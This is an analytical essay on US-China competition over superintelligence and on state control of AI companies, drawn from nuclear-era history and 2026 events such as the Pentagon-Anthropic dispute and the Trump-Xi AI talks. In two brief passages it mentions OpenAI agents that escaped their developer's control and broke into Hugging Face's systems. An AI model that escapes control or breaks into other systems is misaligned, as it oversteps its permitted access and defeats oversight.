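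The public evidence suggests that Xi wants China to be strong in AI, wants the party in charge of it, and had not, by the time of these statements, organised the country around getting superintelligence first. It is a poor guide to what he would do if he changed his mind, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. The American achievements of 2026 may have affected Xi's thinking in ways that have not yet appeared in any plan. Rendall and colleagues argue that China might feel compelled to race if the belief that it is already racing becomes widespread.

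The dispute matters most to a leader who would prefer that both sides held back, because that leader's choice depends on how likely the rival is to be racing. The evidence about China could reasonably lead such a leader to either choice. The dispute makes no difference to a leader who agrees with Bessent that nothing else matters.

### Leaders who asked for restraint

Some leaders have taken AI at least as seriously as Trump and drawn the opposite conclusion. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, told the same session of the General Assembly that AI was "the most consequential technology in the history of mankind". He said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he favoured cooperation. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked for one set of global principles and planned to make AI the main theme of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

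Stubb is the clearest example of a head of state who believes in the technology's power and asks for cooperation. But Finland could not win a race to superintelligence, so he gives up nothing by opposing one. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Britain and France. Borenstein reports that other countries were anxious about being left behind by the United States and China. An agreement to slow down would ease that worry as well as improve safety. These leaders, like the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement, show that people can believe in AI's power without wanting to race, but we can't tell from their example what they would do if their own countries had the world's best laboratories.

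Guterres and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, were also worried about different things. Guterres spoke of "killer robots" and of machines making decisions about life and death, while Macron talked about protecting children. These warnings concern how armies use AI and how companies sell it, so a government could act on both and still race to develop AI as fast as it liked. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, complained that Guterres had treated AI as a science-fiction film and Trump had treated it as a non-issue, when the useful question was which mechanisms could keep powerful systems under control.

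Better counter-evidence would come from someone who governs one of the two leading countries. Xi's insistence on human control comes closest, but China is behind, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to recommend restraint. Jeffries asked for a slowdown knowing that the United States was ahead, but he was in opposition, and Barack Obama was advising the Democrats to campaign on AI, mostly on safety, children and jobs. The Democrats then won their majority. In 2027 they will have to decide whether to pass a law that slows American companies while China continues, and Trump has already said he is ready to use his veto.

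## Government control of AI companies and computing power

Whether a president signs or vetoes a safety law, AI stays with its private owners. A president who expected AI to bring a decisive advantage might not accept that. A handful of companies own the most advanced American systems, so a chief executive would be the first to hold the advantage. That executive could refuse an order, sell the system abroad, lose it to spies or, in the worst case, use it against the government. Arms makers seldom pose this problem because the government is their main customer and takes possession of the weapons it buys, whereas an AI company keeps its model and sells access to it.

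A president who gains control of an AI laboratory also loses one reason to slow it down, so racing is more tempting when laboratories are easier to seize.

Governments also interfere with companies for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, and the best clue to their motive is what officials ask for. Officials who want money ask for shares or fees, while those who fear losing control of AI ask for tests and the power to stop a release. Demands for secrecy, priority access to computing power and control over how a model is used come closest to showing that officials believe AI will give a decisive advantage, although any army would want these things too.

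### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, Congress made a new Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of the country's fissionable material and of the plants that produced it in quantity. Anyone who already had such material had to give it up in return for fair payment. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making atomic bombs or fissionable material. Companies such as General Electric ran the plants as contractors.

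The act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the commission released it. Normally an official has to decide that a document is secret, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen working from published papers, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government used a later version of the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

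Scientists had a good deal of influence over who controlled the technology under the act, but less over how secret it became. Szilard and others campaigned against an earlier bill that they thought would leave the army in charge, and they got a civilian commission. The first draft by the act's sponsor, Brien McMahon, encouraged the commission to publish, but Congress tightened the secrecy rules after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. McMahon later pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

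The nuclear monopoly was easy to create because the government had built nearly everything it took over. AI companies have private owners and are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. Much AI knowledge is already public, so a born-secret rule could cover only discoveries made after it took effect.

### Truman and the steel mills

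On 8 April 1952, with the United States fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Congress had not authorized the seizure. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize property had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. The steel seizure fell into the weakest category, because Congress had considered giving presidents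 this power in labour disputes and had decided not to.

Two laws let the government seize property in some circumstances. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose procedure the government's lawyers described as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that part of the act expire in 1953. The other, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that is still in force, lets a president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain compulsory military orders. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and no court has decided whether a trained model counts as either.

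Under *Youngstown*, a president's conviction, however sincere, is not a legal ground for seizure. But the ruling gives an AI company only limited protection. The government held the steel mills for 55 days before it lost, and some researchers expect an intelligence explosion to take less time than that. A court can return a steel mill in much the same condition, but returning a model would not remove any copies the government had made. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, also thought that a president might act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it. A president who believed that a rival was weeks from superintelligence would claim that such an emergency existed.

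### What a president can do now

Present law gives a president many ways to put pressure on an AI company and very few ways to own one.

| Power | What it lets a president do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Make companies accept government orders and fill them first | The president must find the item scarce, critical and essential to defence |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Lend to, subsidise or buy from companies to expand supply | Congress controls the money and must approve larger purchases |
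| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Collect information and arrange voluntary agreements between companies | It gives no power to run a company |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze property and block deals in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Export controls | Require licences to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad | They do not reach purely domestic use |
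| Procurement law | Exclude a supplier from government contracts | The supplier keeps its technology |
| Share purchases | Gain whatever rights come with the shares | The company normally has to agree |

Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act most useful to a government that wants to race. A president could use it to order cloud companies to serve a government training run before their other customers. In its call for a Manhattan Project, the US-China Commission wanted AI supplies to get a "DX rating", which is a priority rating under Title I. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also set conditions on buying shares. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. Its limits on Title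 I would restrain a president less than they seem to, because presidents declare emergencies freely.

Use of the Defense Production Act is poor evidence of belief in superintelligence. Biden's motive was safety when he used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report their safety tests. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critical history from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how governments of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries under the act. Most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but on 8 October Trump announced plans to spend up to $150 million under it on oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

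Emergency economic powers are narrower than they look. A president might argue that they cover AI companies with foreign investors, such as Anthropic, which has taken money from state funds in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not let Trump impose tariffs. Three of the justices held that even in emergencies presidents need clear authority from Congress for measures of great economic importance, and they counted the lack of any precedent against Trump. Judges who reasoned that way would probably be hostile to a president who used the same law to take over OpenAI.

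### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The hardest test of these powers so far began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had to rely on the military's promise to comply, since it could neither see what the military did with Claude nor switch it off. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

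The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Dario Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Amodei's concerns were understandable. Hegseth gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

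Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, are military contractors. They thought the government's conduct was close to the start of a "partial nationalization", in which it tries to take a technology and, if it can't, destroys the company as a warning to others.

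The government never carried out its more drastic threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. The case would have been difficult because federal rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were among those terms.

The label rested on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on the first, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage military systems. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found their conduct hard to reconcile with real fear of sabotage. Days before applying the label, Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential.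 On 4 March, the day after he signed the formal designation, his under secretary wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. They read the law as covering a supplier's actions, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant it to cover hostile and deceptive acts. Before this dispute, the only publicly reported use of either law was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss security company with reported links to Russia.

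The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from its supply chain for now, while Lin's ruling against the wider measures stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

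The Pentagon had a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) says that a company may decline the government's business but that the military cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who otherwise side with Anthropic, accept that such a vendor could be a single point of failure in wartime. Voters also did not choose Amodei to decide how the army fights. But a buyer that finds a supplier's terms unacceptable usually buys from another, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do that.

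A leader who believed AI would bring a decisive advantage would demand "full, unrestricted access," as Hegseth did. But the government then threw Anthropic out instead of trying to compel it, which fits that belief badly, and Trump wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it." Officials became more interested in April, when Anthropic showed them Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. According to Lin, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was using the model. Better technology seems to have restored relations after negotiation had failed to. The dispute is better evidence of how this government treats a company that resists it than of what it expects AI to become.

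The Anthropic dispute also showed that a government can get much of what it wants from an AI company without owning it. The trade group CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* that the appeals ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a means of coercing suppliers. If the ruling survives, a company that writes safety limits into a military contract will risk exclusion for enforcing them. Some companies may leave the limits out, in which case there would be no dispute for a court to review.

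### A public share in the companies

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him: "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Five days later he said he would meet 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", which would then "become very rich". He had already taken government stakes in Intel and US Steel. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had just proposed that the public own half of each large AI company.

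OpenAI offered a 5 per cent stake in itself. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes CNBC's estimate that the stake was worth about $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March. That is about $125 for each American. Buying the whole company at that valuation would have cost roughly as much as the United States spent on defence in 2024.

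Politics and money explain the proposal better than fear of a rival. Lichtenberg describes growing anger about AI among Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, who attacked the companies over jobs, copyright and their concentration of power. A small stake might ease some of that anger, but it would not give the government control over a model. The terms of a stake matter more than its size. The government has a golden share in US Steel, which lets the president veto particular decisions, but it agreed to be a passive owner of its roughly 10 per cent of Intel. A golden share that covered when an AI company could release a model, or who could have a copy, would give a president more power than owning half the company's shares without voting rights.

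Even a passive stake could affect safety, because the Treasury would lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of its shares. Trump already had strong economic reasons to oppose a slowdown, and cheques to voters would give later presidents another reason to oppose one.

### Chips abroad and Taiwan

A government can also try to control the computing power that its rivals use. American export rules had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*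 that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such data centres entirely.

This is the strongest sign of a security motive among the interventions of 2026, because it reduces American chip companies' sales and brings the government no revenue. It is hard to reconcile with Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. He wanted the government to take 25 per cent of the proceeds from those sales. Trump may have put commerce first in that case, or different officials may have different aims.

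Belief in a decisive advantage would also raise the risk of conflict over Taiwan. If the first superintelligence will run on chips made in Taiwan, China could delay an American victory by stopping production there, without striking the United States. Washington would have to treat defending Taiwan as defending its own lead. Chip controls strengthen China's motive, as the moderator of the Paris war game noted. The new plants in Arizona will eventually make such an attack less useful, which gives China a reason to act before they are finished, as in any commitment problem.

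China still depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips, and a war over the island would wreck much of China's trade. China could not expect to capture working factories, because they need equipment, parts and engineers from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. An attack could only deny new chips to others, and American companies would keep the ones they already had. Attacking would look like a terrible choice to a leader who expects AI to spread gradually, but less so to one who thinks that coming second means permanent subjection.

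### Whether control would make AI safer

Some people want governments to take over the AI companies regardless of who is in office. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. Ackerman distrusts the companies whether they are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to raise money, so this case for public control does not depend on superintelligence. In 2026, however, nationalisation would have given the technology to a president who called the executives' requests for regulation a hoax.

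In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as government shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships, because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He would instead address people's concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulations. This is sensible advice if AI resembles earlier information technologies, but it will not persuade a leader who thinks AI resembles nuclear weapons, since few people want market competition and experimentation in those.

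Besides reducing the number of competing projects, a state monopoly could keep the most dangerous models off the market, as it has with nuclear weapons, which no private company has ever sold. But it would also bring secrecy, which officials can use to protect themselves. In April 1947 an officer wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission should release no document about experiments on humans that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Most Americans did not learn how extensive the experiments had been until the 1990s. The commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely for that reason.

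Much of what the public knew about the dangers of AI in September 2026 came from employees who spoke freely. Under a born-secret law, Jacob Coxon could still have resigned from Anthropic, but he and Evan Hubinger might have risked prison by explaining what worried them. Private companies also keep secrets, and OpenAI chose how much to disclose about its escaped agents. But journalists, courts and former staff can uncover a company's secrets more easily than a government's. Government secrets do sometimes come out, as the Pentagon's internal memorandum did through Anthropic's lawsuits.

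In 1954 Congress began letting private companies own nuclear reactors if they had a licence and accepted inspection. A similar system for AI could let the government stop a dangerous training run without giving it the model. That would satisfy a president who mainly feared losing control of AI, but one who wanted a strategic advantage from it would have to go further. A leader's choice between licensing and ownership would therefore be better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches.

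A treaty also requires some form of government control. Truman could offer to hand over American bombs in 1946 because the government owned them. A president cannot promise China that American laboratories will stop unless the law can make them. China would have little reason to rely on the accord of September 2026, which Trump described only as "morally binding".

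## Two powers dividing control of a technology

A president with firm control of the American AI companies could offer China a bargain in which both countries stop, or one in which both carry on together and keep everyone else from catching up. Roosevelt and Churchill chose to share the atomic bomb and exclude others in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Kennedy and Nixon considered something similar with the Soviet Union, and Trump and Xi have begun to discuss AI in terms vague enough to lead to either bargain.

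### Why a convinced leader might share

In the two-state game, a leader who valued the prize at 50 expected 35 from racing alone, −15 if both states raced and 0 if both held back. Suppose the two leaders could also develop superintelligence at the same pace, watch each other's work and stop every other country from building it. Together they would dominate everyone else, though not each other, and each might value that at 20. Without the need to hurry, they might keep the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent. Each could then expect 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, compared with 0 if both held back and −15 if both raced.

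Sharing might also be easier to enforce. A state that secretly raced could still score 35, but if its partner found out in time, both would race and score −15. If the chance of discovery is p, a cheat's expected score is 35 − 50p. Under the sharing deal, cheating is no longer worthwhile once p reaches 42 per cent. Under mutual restraint, p must reach 70 per cent, because a cheat has less to lose.

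Other countries would run the same 5 per cent risk without any say in it, and if the project succeeded they would be at the mercy of its owners. On these numbers, leaders would prefer sharing to restraint only if the joint programme's risk were below about 17 per cent. A leader who expects a decisive advantage and has little fear of losing control would therefore rather share, while one who is very afraid would rather everybody stopped.

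Outsiders trying to tell such a division from a safety agreement could look at whether the two states slowed their own work and let others check it.

### The American sounding of 1963

By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war over Cuba, and both had reason to worry about China, which was building an atomic bomb. Soviet experts had helped China until Moscow withdrew them in 1960. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link for emergencies. A month later the diplomat Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests.

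On 15 July Kennedy cabled Harriman to ask Khrushchev how they might stop the Chinese nuclear programme, and about his "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept US action". Kennedy did not specify the action, but officials in Washington were studying air strikes and sabotage. Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion and said China was years from being a nuclear danger. He was also competing with Mao Zedong for the loyalty of the world's communist parties, and could hardly have helped the Americans attack a communist country.

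President Johnson's advisers tried again in September 1964 to enlist the Soviet Union against China's nuclear program, but the Soviet ambassador replied as though the Chinese bomb were already a fact. China tested one on 16 October. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Johnson's government did not attack alone, partly because a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. Officials who had expected the Chinese bomb to be decisive might have taken the risk.

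The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban on 5 August 1963 without any understanding about China. They agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the three signatories' monopoly. It had a point, since states with testing experience could continue underground. But the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which benefited people everywhere, including in countries that refused to sign.

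### Two classes of state

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The two powers' main response was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The American and Soviet delegations, which co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, presented identical drafts of the treaty there in August 1967, and it opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

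The treaty allows nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded one before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no date.

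Indian diplomats called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nuclear apartheid, and India never joined. Franz Josef Strauss, the West German finance minister, compared it to a Treaty of Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". West Germany had particular reason to complain, because preventing a German bomb was one of the Soviet Union's chief aims.

Still, the great powers did not simply impose the treaty. Ireland, which had no prospect of a bomb, had proposed the idea at the United Nations in 1958. A country without nuclear weapons gains a good deal if its neighbours promise not to build them either. About 190 states eventually joined, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Some of the others would have gone without them anyway, but the treaty probably helped, partly because Washington and Moscow each put pressure on their own allies.

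The two leading states restrained themselves far less. Together they had fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. Each also carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 ban than before it.

### The Soviet sounding of 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was the one looking for a partner against China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought in March over an island in the Ussuri River. On 18 August Boris Davydov, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department and asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants. He argued that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades.

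Nixon had told his advisers four days earlier that it was against American interests to let the Soviet Union smash China. In September a senior State Department official, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that a large escalation of the quarrel would deeply concern the United States. It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders were planning an attack or wanted to frighten China into talks about the border, which began in October. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suspected that Soviet leaders also wanted the world to think Washington was part of the plan.

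Moscow in 1963 and Washington in 1969 each decided that it had more to gain by leaving China alone. A joint strike would have removed the one country that could help either power against the other. Nixon benefited quickly because China feared the Soviet Union and welcomed American friendship. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

### The agreement of 1973

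The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, kept looking for a joint arrangement. In 1970 Soviet negotiators suggested that the two powers act together against any third nuclear state planning a "provocative" attack, which the Americans took to mean China. In 1972 Brezhnev proposed that the two countries renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger objected that this would leave both free to use them against anyone else, and would undermine NATO, which relied on the American nuclear threat. He spent a year making the proposal less dangerous, with much drafting help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow.

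Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. They promised to avoid threatening or using force against each other, each other's allies or other countries in ways that might endanger peace. If a dispute anywhere seemed to risk nuclear war, they would "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other". A separate article preserved their obligations to their allies.

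French leaders suspected a condominium, meaning joint rule by the superpowers. Kissinger had shown drafts of the agreement to Chinese leaders, who objected that it would help two states dominate the world. In August, the Chinese prime minister, Zhou Enlai, told a party congress that the superpowers colluded as well as competed.

The charge was tested within four months. On 24 October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet troops to Egypt together to enforce a ceasefire, and hinted that he might otherwise send his own. This would have been joint rule. The American government refused, put its forces around the world on higher alert and warned Brezhnev that acting alone would break the June agreement, all without consulting its European allies. In November the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the superpowers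 had treated Europe as a "non-person". He was right that Europe had been excluded, but the superpowers were not ruling together.

| Agreement | Who accepted limits | Who verified | Did the two leading states slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | All who signed, but underground tests remained legal | Each state, with its own detectors | No |
| NPT, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons | International inspectors, in those states | No |
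| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Each other's satellites | Yes, in missile defence |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Both, on their conduct but not their weapons | Nobody | No |

The missile treaty is an exception. The two powers negotiated it alone, but it limited only themselves, so an agreement between two states can promote safety without dividing control of a technology. The NPT comes closest to such a division, and it has also been the most successful of the four at keeping the weapon from spreading. The burden fell on the states that gave up the bomb, which accepted inspections and a permanently lower status while the nuclear powers went on arming.

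### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs.

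The two governments published almost identical accounts of the agreement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In each, the countries establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. But the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI, even though the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote "in" November. The American wording is looser, since an earlier conversation would satisfy it.

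Neither passage defines an incident. The United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

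The United States and the Soviet Union did better in their 1971 agreement on accidental war. They promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Officials could tell from this wording when they had to do so. An AI incident is harder to define, since it could be a stolen model, a hacked hospital or an agent that has escaped its developer's control.

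Even a loosely defined channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent some dangerous mistakes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer could as easily have broken into a Chinese company's, and Beijing might have mistaken that for an American attack. A warning from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had launched a cyberattack would also have good reason to blame a runaway agent. The two sides would need to exchange some technical evidence to make the channel credible.

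### The "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. He also rejected strong regulation of SI that day, saying "Frankly, I won't allow that." These quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which may have translated them back into English.

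The only specific guardrail either side has described concerns military use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations. A drone that picks its own targets would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. The Shenzhen understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but there is no sign of a written text or of any way to check compliance. It also would not slow the development of AI, since a company could still build a superintelligence while people approved every military strike.

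It is uncertain whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked when it would meet, referred the question to the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 11 November Bessent said that the government had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. He also hoped to use the Shenzhen meeting to discuss a warning channel and standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). But on 24 November a caption to a column in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next dialogue as due that month. There is no public sign of a separate session by the end of the month. The leaders' own conversation may have been meant to count as the dialogue, and they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

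### Safety, division or neither

So far the agreements do very little to slow anyone down. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

There are some signs that control is being divided. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. If Washington will discuss the dangers of AI with Beijing but not through the United Nations, other countries have no part in the talks that matter most. China has not accepted that position. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who wanted the UN to remain the main channel.

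The stronger evidence is against a division, because China looks like one of the excluded countries rather than a partner in excluding others. The American government announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which it would not have done if it wanted to share the technology with China. It also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries that month, which led a Chinese spokeswoman to object to closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service.

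The agreements therefore most resemble the hotline of 1963, which let rivals talk in an emergency but limited nobody's weapons. They are neither a safety regime nor a division of control, though future agreements could turn them into either. The two governments would be dividing control if they began to restrict other countries' access to chips, or agreed to stop publishing models that anyone could download while their own laboratories carried on. It would be a step towards safety if they agreed on what a developer must do before releasing a system, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri recommends in the Caixin column, and applied those requirements to their own companies.

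Because trade officials run the talks, they can offer tariff cuts in return for safety rules, but they can just as easily trade a safety rule away.

### Proposals for a cartel

Some proposals for concentrating control of AI come from people who fear the technology. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggest a moratorium on developing advanced AI everywhere except in one international laboratory. This would end the race among the consortium's members. But it would still create a monopoly, and if the consortium decided to go ahead with development, the whole world would be exposed to its mistakes.

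Other proposals put a group of allies in charge. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) calls for an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chains, gain a military advantage through AI and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits and use their control of the chip supply to stop others from undercutting them. This is closer to a safety agreement than Amodei's plan because the members would regulate themselves. Under both plans, China would have to choose between joining on someone else's terms and racing.

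Under a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, the United States and China would lead, but they would also have to stop training models that exceed a cap on computing power. The cap would apply to everyone, and large groups of chips would be monitored. As with the missile treaty of 1972, two powers could start the agreement, and it would limit both.

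### The objections

The excluded countries would give up more than non-nuclear states did under the NPT. A country can build power stations without building bombs, so the treaty could offer peaceful reactors in exchange. With AI, the same system might be able to disarm a rival, design medicines and run factories. A country without the most capable systems might fall steadily behind in wealth as well as arms. Russia, India and France also have nuclear weapons to back up any objection.

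Outsiders also have more leverage than most countries had in 1968. Chip production depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan, and the two powers could not exclude them from the bargain without risking their own supply. But no country outside the two is now as useful an ally as China was to Nixon. The temptation to side with the excluded power, which undid the Soviet approach of 1969, would therefore be weaker, so a division over AI might last longer than one over nuclear weapons.

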